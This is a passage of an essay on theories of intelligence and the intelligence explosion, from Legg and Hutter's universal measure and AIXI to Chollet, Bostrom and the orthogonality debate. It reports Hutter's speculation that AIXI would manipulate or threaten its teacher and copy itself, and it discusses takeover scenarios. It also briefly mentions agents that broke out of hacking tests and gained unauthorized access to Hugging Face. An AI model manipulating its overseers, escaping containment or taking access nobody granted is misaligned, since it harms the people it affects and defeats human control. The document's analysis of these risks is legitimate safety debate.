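Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns half the reward in each of the other two scores about 0.19. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

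The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on it.

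Legg and Hutter's measure answers the complaint that nobody had explained what intelligence is, and they published it three years before Chalmers' paper. The score is an expected reward, so it not only ranks agents but also gives the difference between two scores a definite meaning. An IQ score only places a person within a population, and a population of machines would change with every new model.

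### Inside and outside

Hutter used thought experiments to separate an explosion of intelligence from one of speed. He imagined a simulated world whose first inhabitants are copies of human minds. If engineers keep adding computing power and use it to run that whole world faster, the inhabitants, whom he calls insiders, notice no change within it, because their clocks and their rivals speed up along with their thoughts. If they have a window onto our world, they see it slow down. If their speed grows as in the halving series, an endless future for them fits into a few years of ours, and our world eventually seems to them to stand still.

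Running only part of the simulated world faster does make a difference:

| What runs faster | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|
| The agent and its surroundings together | Nothing |
| Only the agent | More time to think about each observation, but less new information per hour of thought |
| Only the surroundings | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it |

Someone whose slow colleagues suddenly start answering at once is in the last of these positions, and will probably make better decisions. Hutter suspected that both kinds of improvement have limits. A person can absorb only so much information in an hour, and a detective with one clue may gain little from thinking about it for a thousand years.

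The formula for universal intelligence supports this distinction between speed and intelligence. The environment in the formula waits for each action, so an explosion that only ran the same programs faster would leave their scores unchanged. But many programs, including most chess programs, search further when they have more time, and their scores would rise. Hutter therefore found it hard to draw a clear boundary between the two.

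Engineers could also use the extra computing power to add more inhabitants. Each inhabitant would think no better than before, though a larger society might invent things faster. Hutter noted that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part in them.

Outsiders, as Hutter calls them, would soon lose track of the insiders. If the insiders lived a million times as fast as we do, we would need eleven and a half days to follow, at our normal pace, what they did in one second of our time, and we would fall further behind every second. Hutter also expected the insiders' activity to look more and more like noise. An advanced society has good reasons to compress what it stores, and a perfectly compressed message is indistinguishable from random digits, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression.

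So the insiders might not notice an explosion, and the outsiders might see only random noise. Hutter compared this to a tree falling in a forest with nobody there to hear it, and asked in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened.

His argument about the insiders works for speed but not for intelligence. If they became more intelligent, they could find out by retrying problems they had once failed to solve. Hutter expected them to keep backup copies of themselves, so they could even wake an old copy and give it the same problems. The outsiders don't need to follow the insiders' thoughts to find out either. Encrypted messages between two banks also look like noise, but customers can tell whether their money has arrived. People can also check some answers that they could never have found. For instance, recovering two huge prime numbers from their product can be practically impossible,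 but multiplying them to check the answer is easy.

In what Hutter called an *inward* explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. In an *outward* one, they turn more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders could not overlook this because they would have to compete with the insiders for matter. He thought the outsiders would probably have to flee, and that before long they could not flee fast enough. They might not recognise what was happening as intelligence.

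### The most intelligent agent possible

The most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, which Hutter had described and named years earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none earns a higher average across all environments when they are weighted this way. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to twenty banknotes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. The man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, but no player knows this. Yes is still the most intelligent answer, given what a player can know by then, though someone not intelligent enough to have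 spotted the pattern might say no and live. An agent that specialises in one task can also beat AIXI at that task.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the complexity of every environment, and even with that information the planning would take far too long. AIXI is useful as an upper limit. If no agent can score higher than AIXI, intelligence has a maximum, and Hutter observed that this seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion.

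Hutter used two games to show what a maximum of intelligence might mean. In noughts and crosses, a player who follows the right strategy never loses, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. In a world containing only this game, computers could become infinitely fast without any explosion of intelligence. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too long on any real computer. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

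Suppose we rate chess programs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play. We could instead report 1/(1 − I), where I is the rating. A program rated 0.9 then scores 10, one rated 0.99 scores 100, and the score becomes infinite on the date a program reaches perfection. Hutter granted that this is a mathematical singularity but doubted that a real explosion would accompany it, because the later programs play only slightly better. He thought the original scale more plausible. On that scale, a perfect program is a thousand times as intelligent as one rated 0.001, but not infinitely more intelligent than every other program.

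Which scale is better depends on how serious a mistake is, so the second is not always a trick. If I is the share of games that a program does not lose, the second scale corresponds to Ord's average run between mistakes. Raising I from 0.9 to 0.99 is a modest improvement for someone playing for small stakes, but someone who would be shot after the first defeat would survive ten times as long on average.

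Hutter also suggested that in a society of agents all close to maximum universal intelligence, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He admitted that the analogy was weak.

The formula supplies a better reason, which Hutter did not give. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, has a weight with 301 zeros after the decimal point. An agent that went from complete failure to complete success in that environment alone would raise its score by no more than that weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine the score almost completely, although nearly all environments are more complex. If curing cancer is among the complex ones, a machine could learn to do it without any visible change in its universal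 intelligence. Small gains in the score could therefore matter enormously, but for the same reason the score is a poor way to detect an explosion.

The maximum would be more informative if we knew how far below it people are. Hutter doubted that people are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but he could not rule it out. He pointed out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that speed alone does not explain the differences. He saw no good reason why the series should stop with us. Legg and Hutter were not even sure that a person would outscore some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for the kind of information that human senses provide, and most computable environments do not provide it.

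*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, adds a reason to expect a slow approach to the maximum. Some programs get closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power, but the simplest of them need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in universal intelligence. Such diminishing returns could stop Good's series of machines. Better programs might gain more from added computing power, but the report leaves open how much more.

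### A society of AIXIs

With this definition, Hutter returned to the question of what a society of superintelligent beings would be like. He assumed that many separate agents would share the simulated world and compete for computing power. Agents that wanted more of it would tend to get it, copy themselves and displace the others. Eventually the society would consist of agents that approximate AIXI as closely as their computers allow. Because AIXI is exactly defined, mathematicians can study such a society before it exists.

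Hutter considered most questions about how AIXI would behave open, but he gave some tentative answers. AIXI would probably trust a teacher, but would also manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. It would probably copy itself if it expected the copies to serve its goals. It would probably not take the equivalent of drugs, because it would lose all later reward by dying early, but it might well kill itself if its upbringing had convinced it that it would go to heaven.

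He was more confident that individual lives would lose value, because people value life partly for how laborious it is to replace. An insider with a backup from yesterday would risk only a day's memories by trying a deadly sport, and a government could stop paying a professor once a digital copy did the same research almost for nothing. He expected these changes long before any singularity.

These predictions are specific, and some are disturbing, but few depend on the definition of intelligence. Hutter predicted that lives would lose value because software is easy to copy, which would be equally true of stupid software. He predicted a struggle for computing power because he assumed that many free agents would compete, and he conceded that a world with a single mind or a strict government could turn out quite differently.

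The idea of a society of AIXIs also has a technical flaw. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate. AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world either. The first problem does not arise for a single AIXI among ordinary programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves. Hutter's programme for studying such societies mathematically may therefore be possible, though with a different agent from the one he proposed.

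### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess needs only a few bits to describe the game, while another may need thousands. Theorists call the computer that fixes the language the *reference machine*. Legg and Hutter knew that changing it could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They took some comfort from a theorem that complexities on any two reference machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But if the translator takes 100 bits, the weight of an environment can still change by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

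Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one possible environment, a particular first action leads to full reward forever, and any other leads to no reward forever. One can design a reference machine that describes this environment so briefly that the environment receives 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If the rewarded action is one that AIXI does not take, AIXI gets nearly the lowest possible score. With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

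AIXI also needs a reference machine of its own, which determines how much probability it assigns to each environment. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, described one that makes AIXI assign a high probability to ending up in "hell", where the reward is zero forever, if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields a tolerable reward, this AIXI never tries anything else, so it never gets evidence that the prediction is wrong. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, its score can be close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence".

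An obvious defence is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. One could also require any acceptable machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by mathematics alone, and Leike and Hutter report that the attempt failed. The defence is probably good enough for ranking agents that differ greatly, since no sensible choice of machine would rank a worm above a person. It helps less with an explosion, where we need to know whether one gain is as large as the one before.

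Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees a deeper problem than the choice of a standard. What software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so he thinks claims about the intelligence of software alone are not objective. He proposes treating the agent as part of its environment, and derives upper limits on intelligent behaviour. These limits suggest that general AI will be safer but more limited than many theorists expect.

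Even with an agreed language, one can ask why simplicity should decide how much each task counts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a definition based on how well an agent makes decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula assumes all environments can be compared and combined into a single number. Legg and Hutter do specify exactly how much each environment counts, which most people can't do for each race when they compare a sprinter with a marathon runner. But they give noughts and crosses more weight than chess because its rules are shorter, and few people would choose that weighting for any other reason.

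### Intelligence and reward

Legg and Hutter used rewards because an examiner cannot explain a task to every agent in words. Dog trainers have the same problem and solve it with treats. Treats do not restrict what a dog can learn, since a trainer can give them for any trick. Similarly, an environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else a computer can check.

This works only for agents that seek the reward. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which seeks as little reward as possible. AIXI gets the highest possible score and its twin the lowest, even though their tasks are exactly as hard, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. Bostrom's paperclip machine might also score badly if it found no way to turn the reward into paperclips. People who worry about dangerous machines would want a measure that gives that machine a high score.

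Legg and Hutter replied that an agent with no goal, or no wish to pursue one, would never show its intelligence, so its intelligence would have no practical consequences. That is a fair reply about agents without goals, but it doesn't cover the paperclip machine, which strongly pursues one. They also admitted that rewards do not really come from the outside world. A person's pain arises in the person, and an agent that controlled its own reward could set it to the maximum, much as people take drugs. They thought a more accurate theory would have a separate system that judges the state of the world and issues rewards.

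Later work ties intelligence less closely to reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents with much more general preferences about what happens, and proves that a best way of acting still exists for them. The theory can then cover a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, but an examiner would have to know that goal before scoring the machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence without reference to goals, as a system's capacity to give many different, correct and independent responses. Its authors regard this capacity as what makes achieving goals possible. However, deciding which responses are correct reintroduces something much like a goal.

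Legg and Hutter were firmer with critics who wanted them to look inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" how a machine succeeds, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter later proved that a lookup table of AIXI's actions can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, if it covers a long enough initial period. But somebody would first have to compute the table, and there is no reason to expect that a machine that only looks up answers could design a better machine.

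### From a definition to an examination

Critics have called universal intelligence a useless measure because no program can calculate it exactly. Legg and Hutter compared it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, but statisticians know from the definition what their practical tests are meant to detect. Defining randomness as whatever passes those tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Veness (2011) made a first attempt at a practical test of universal intelligence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

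José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already published a related test in 1998. In their C-test, people or machines continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j, and each question is rated by a computable form of complexity that includes the time a program takes to run. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updated the test with language models as the reference machines. To rate a question, the procedure searches for the lowest-scoring hint that enables a small language model to continue the series. The score is the hint's improbability under the model, in bits, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the answer. Each additional bit in the rating doubles the search for someone who starts without the hint.

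Hernández-Orallo generated 151 questions and gave twelve AI models the 51 that passed every check with the main reference model. Fewer models solved the harder questions, with a correlation of −0.79 between a question's difficulty rating and success on it. The best of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated one-in-three chance of solving a question rated at 190 bits, and the hardest question was rated at 380. The reference model was far weaker than the models it helped to examine, so a weak examiner can set and mark questions that a stronger mind cannot yet answer. Hutter's outsiders might therefore be able to measure intelligence far above their own for quite a while before everything looked like random noise to them.

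The choice of reference machine still matters. With the main reference model, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the one-in-three level at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models as the reference. With one of them, Phi-4, the figures were 97 and 125, which reversed the order of Haiku and Flash-Lite. The sets of questions were small and not identical, so chance may explain some of this, but Leike and Hutter found the same problem with much stranger machines. The test also contains only series, all in English and mostly about Western culture, and Hernández-Orallo hopes to extend it to games.

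Hernández-Orallo's scale has a true zero and no maximum, so it avoids the ceiling that worried Hutter. But like the Elo scale it is logarithmic, so it does not settle whether progress is explosive. If a model gained ten bits every year, its score would rise steadily, while the amount of searching needed for the questions it could solve would grow about a thousandfold each year. People who disagreed about whether this was an "explosion" could at least specify whether they meant growth in bits or in the amount of searching.

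Legg and Hutter no longer rely on their formula to say where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence only as a guide to what lies between a human mind and AIXI, and say they do not mean it literally. By their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Unlike Good's definition, this one allows for teamwork.

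## Is intelligence one thing, and does it bring power? 2012 to 2026

People who worry about an intelligence explosion need a definition of intelligence that covers machines with harmful goals. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser (2012) and Anna Salamon define it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", judged by the agent's own preferences. Roughly, an intelligent agent is good at getting what it wants in many different fields while using few resources. A machine that wants paperclips and is very good at making them can therefore count as intelligent, even if it ignores whatever reward an examiner offers. Good had compared his machine with people, but this definition does not mention them. Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped it would avoid complaints like Greenfield's about human-centred notions of intelligence.

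Legg and Hutter had deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, but Muehlhauser and Salamon included it, because two agents can have the same power to shape the world although one of them seems to go about it more intelligently. They adopted Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested measuring optimisation power by how small a target the agent hits. If 1,024 outcomes are possible and an agent brings about the one it likes best, it has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. If time is the resource, an agent that does this in an hour is ten times as intelligent as one that needs ten hours.

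The definition has a proper unit, but dividing by resources produces strange results. An agent that achieves one bit in one second scores ten times as high as an agent that achieves 100 bits in 1,000 seconds, although only the 100-bit agent can do anything difficult. The score also depends on which resource we choose. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if we divide by energy, a person may score higher than a data centre that outperforms them at everything. People who fear the data centre will care about its total optimisation power rather than its power per unit of energy.

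Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the comparison with people. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and it can do so in three ways, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now.
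- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however many of them try.

Speed and quality correspond closely to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The collective form is the useful addition, because Good had compared his machine only with individuals, and in 2003 Bostrom still did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence because it was too loosely organised.

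The guide illustrates the differences with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. It is not obvious what a mind ten times better in quality would be. We can therefore define an explosion of speed or of numbers exactly, but not one of quality, and quality is what most people have in mind when they imagine something far more intelligent than us.

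Bostrom did not think the distinction would matter much in the long run because each form, though good at different tasks, could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, called this "an odd conclusion" and took greatly speeded-up intelligence as his example. A million years of fast human thought about how minds work would probably produce something, but it could produce a mind of higher quality only if people can design one at all, which nobody has shown.

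Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to far surpass us also concern speed and numbers more than quality. Computer components can be ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast. Engineers can copy a program as often as they like and edit a copy without harming the original. Editing might improve quality, if someone knows what to change.

Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, argued that the word "intelligence" can be vague and cover a jumble of different abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. He objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine every intelligent system as a maximiser of reward. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind keeps reorganising itself as its surroundings change, and he thought the dangers looked smaller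 on that view. But they would be smaller only if engineers built no other kind of mind, because a machine that maximises some foolish quantity is just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

### Is the human level a threshold?

Walsh, who assumed for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured, objected to the way many writers treat the human level as special. Bostrom, for example, had predicted in an earlier paper that machines would be roughly our equals only briefly before surpassing us. Walsh replied that people occupy one stretch of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and that nobody says whether the machine must surpass an average person or the smartest one who ever lived. Walsh also anticipated the answer that people are special because only they build things that amplify their intellect. That answer assumes that we are intelligent enough to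 start an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered Walsh's six main arguments, but not his remark that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To argue that the human level is a meaningful threshold, he appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what an idealised computer can. This would put a real boundary between people and mice. But a home computer from 1980 with unlimited memory would be on the human side of that boundary, and nobody expected one to redesign itself.

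The human level matters because people currently do AI research. A machine that can do only part of a researcher's job must wait for people to do the rest. Human ability *at AI research* is therefore a threshold, because a machine that reaches it no longer has to wait, even if it can't match people at other tasks.

Yampolskiy was bolder about Vinge's dog, an example Walsh had used to argue that speed is not intelligence. He pointed out that nobody has tried training a dog for a thousand years, and that some people who lack much of their brain tissue live nearly normal lives, so brains may be more adaptable than they look. He added that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so anyone who thought faster would score higher. That is true, but it is a better argument against the tests than for the claim that a faster dog would be more intelligent.

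Yampolskiy thought the strongest of Walsh's objections was probably the distinction between being good at a task and being able to improve one's intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would by definition beat people at AI research, so it would improve itself if improvement were possible. But he conceded that whether it is possible remained speculation.

### Chollet and the situation of a mind

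Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) went further than Walsh by denying that general intelligence exists. He argued that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so nobody can raise its intelligence very far by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky responded to the essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

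One of Chollet's arguments uses a theorem known as "no free lunch", by which no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" to see it used this way and called the theorem trivial. Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with the argument by comparing ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
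- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 1/2, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and eventually learns the bias of any coin.
- A person can also notice that a sequence goes heads, tails, heads, tails, and predict the next toss almost with certainty, while Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2.

Each method on Yudkowsky's list handles more kinds of sequence than the one before. None of them would beat chance in a world where every sequence was equally likely, but in that world a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Our world is not like that, so some minds can be more general than others in it, and Chollet's theorem does not show otherwise. The list only ranks the methods, though, so we cannot tell from it whether the step from Laplace's rule to a person is larger than the step before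 it.

Chollet had better arguments from human life. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and most lead fairly ordinary lives. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains follow nearly the same design, so we can learn little from their differences about what another design could do. He argued that, by the same reasoning, the modest achievements of the cleverest chimpanzees would show that no human could walk on the Moon. Evolution did not prepare us for the Moon, but people managed there because it resembles the Earth in the ways that matter for reasoning.

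This refutes the idea that human geniuses mark the upper limit of intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a better brain would be enough by itself, because the people who reached the Moon also had books, factories and several hundred thousand colleagues. Language models have since provided some support for both men. The models get most of their knowledge from text that human civilisation produced, as Chollet would expect, but they absorb it in months, while a child spends years learning a tiny part of it.

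Chollet also argued that no individual could build an AI, since it takes a whole civilisation, and that no AI could build a better one alone. Yudkowsky replied with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed thousands of years of human study in three days. He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The abilities of many people evidently do not combine very well, and a single machine might avoid their difficulties in communicating. But Go is an unusually convenient example, because the program has the exact rules and can work out who won without consulting the outside world, while people usually have to train a new AI design to find out whether it works.

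In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet made his idea more exact by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from the old. AlphaGo Zero looks less impressive by this standard. It played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, while a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The program became the better player, but it needed about 45 times as many games.

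Chollet's definition captures something that a list of skills leaves out, and it would help us predict how a machine will handle a problem nobody has met before. It is less useful for predicting how powerful the machine will be, because a machine that needs millions of games to learn can make up for it by playing them in three days. Yudkowsky would not have minded giving up the word "intelligence". He observed in the MIRI reply that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and told anyone who did not want to call that an intelligence gap to "call it what you like".

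### One word in two premises

The river has a bank, and banks lend money, but rivers do not lend money. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspected a similar slip in the usual argument that superintelligence could end the human race. They set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
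3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

Bostrom calls the second premise, that any intelligence can be paired with any goal, the *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon thought both premises were probably true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The prediction that machines will escape our control concerns *general intelligence*, an ability like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a goal that somebody else has set.

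If we mean general intelligence throughout, a machine that surpasses us in virtually every field should be able to think about its goals and change them, as people can. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, might one day decide that it was a waste of a life. If the machine can do the same, it is no longer clear that its intelligence can be combined with every possible goal.

Suppose instead that we mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs that play Go have had superhuman instrumental intelligence for years, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to notice that it is a machine in a room with an off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose this battle and win the war. A program that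 can think like the general should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear it expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and to work out that killing everyone would improve its chances. They do not expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon could find no principle that would allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

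Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the program can consider all these thoughts without accepting them all, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then nothing is more important than winning at Go, and the program is right to reject the idea that something else is. The off switch does matter by this standard, because it affects how many games the program wins. Häggström therefore considers all intelligence instrumental and holds that the argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence".

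Häggström agrees with Bostrom that a machine whose goal is paperclips would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips it would lead to, and so would nearly always keep the old one. He adds an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts ecosystems as its goal instead, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The first machine changes its goal at once, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

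Häggström's answer works for a machine with a single definite goal that defines what "better" means to it. He grants that the case is less clear if some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, since a very intelligent machine might find this out. The machine would still have to care about what it found. Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility that a machine could see what is right and lack the will to do it, as a smoker can sincerely conclude that he ought to stop and then light another cigarette. They reply that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it.

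But the case for danger requires only that some very capable machines might have harmful goals and keep them, not that *any* goal can go with *any* level of intelligence. People have general intelligence and can reflect on their aims, yet some highly intelligent people have organised massacres. There is now some evidence from machines too. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their isolated hacking tests looked well beyond the problem they were set, and this did not lead them to respect other people's property.

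Even if Müller and Cannon are right, they have not shown a fault in the argument for the explosion itself. In a series of machines that design better machines, each needs skill at design, but none has to consider what the machines are for. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge that a highly capable instrumental AI could do catastrophic damage.

### Power in place of intelligence

Several writers have proposed leaving intelligence out and discussing power directly. Hanson did so in a reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reproduced in a later blog post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*. He argued that their fears concern descendants who have more capacity than we do and different values, and that it hardly matters whether the capacity comes from intelligence or from raw physical power. Parents have always faced this problem, he said, and faster change makes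 it worse. The post objects that one could also call a nuclear weapon our "child", and that the resemblance between AI systems and descendants has to be shown in the relevant respects. This is a good objection to the word "descendants", but it doesn't address Hanson's point about capacity.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this kind of distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They hold that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Our brains are much like those of people before farming, yet we can alter the climate because we have knowledge and tools that they lacked. In their view, AI is another such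 tool. People who use it will become more powerful too, and they can decide how much power to hand over to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI could greatly exceed human ability at some of the tasks that would bring power. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Deeper calculation improves play in chess almost without limit, but much of an election's outcome depends on chance, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

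The prediction is commendably definite, but a small advantage can bring a great deal of power if one can use it often. An investor who wins 55% of even-money bets does only slightly better than chance on each one, but after a thousand independent bets has a better than 99% chance of being ahead. Casinos make money from smaller advantages. To establish that superhuman forecasting would not matter, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that nobody could use the advantage many times, or that everyone would soon have it.

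Their other claim, that people can choose how much power to give away, holds only if machines don't take power for themselves. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that a sufficiently able machine might not need people to give it power. If it could design proteins that fold as it wished, it could build its own biological machinery and would then depend very little on the human economy. Nobody knows how hard that would be. Breaking into computers is easier, and the agents that entered Hugging Face got access that no one had decided to grant them.

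Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, kept intelligence in the picture but asked how much more of it would be worth. Economists talk about the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning what one more worker or field adds to the harvest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and listed what might hold them down:

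- Cells, animals and machinery take time to respond, however fast the experimenter thinks.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists are already very ingenious, and what they need is a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and people's reluctance stand in the way of many changes.
- The laws of physics do not give way at all.

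He nevertheless expected AI to speed up biology tenfold, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress, that the same few scientists often make several of them, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use them to edit genes. This suggests that talent was scarce and that more of it would help, which supports a large speed-up better than it supports a tenfold one.

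Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is stricter about the limits. He writes an agent's competence, its ability to affect the world, as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with full intelligence but only 0.1 of knowledge and of control scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12. Taking away all its intelligence lowers the score to 0.11, while raising its control to 0.5 lifts it to 0.6. An idiot with the launch codes is more dangerous than a genius in a cell.

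Luuk calls the formula a minimal sketch, and one should not lean on its numbers. It also treats as separate three things that affect one another, since an intelligent agent can acquire knowledge and talk its way into control. Luuk therefore studied how fast intelligence can produce new knowledge. In his model, an agent tests one idea after another. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is

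β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one idea in a hundred is productive. A superintelligence with β = 0.9 succeeds on 90% of its tests and an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 on 11%, so the superintelligence is about eight times as fast. If half of all ideas are productive, it is less than twice as fast, because the ordinary researcher often picks a productive idea by luck. The advantage never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine times, however rare productive ideas are. Tests take equally long for both, so if each takes a month, the superintelligence still needs a little over a month for every success.

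The ceiling of nine depends on Luuk's value for ordinary researchers, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. The model also fixes the length of a test, but a clever experimenter often finds a quicker test or learns more from the same one. Yudkowsky argued against Chollet that intelligent agents try to get around bottlenecks and often succeed, which he said is why the world economy did not stop growing when it ran short of some necessity. He added that a limit need not be low, since a supernova's heat is finite and yet no suit will protect a person from it.

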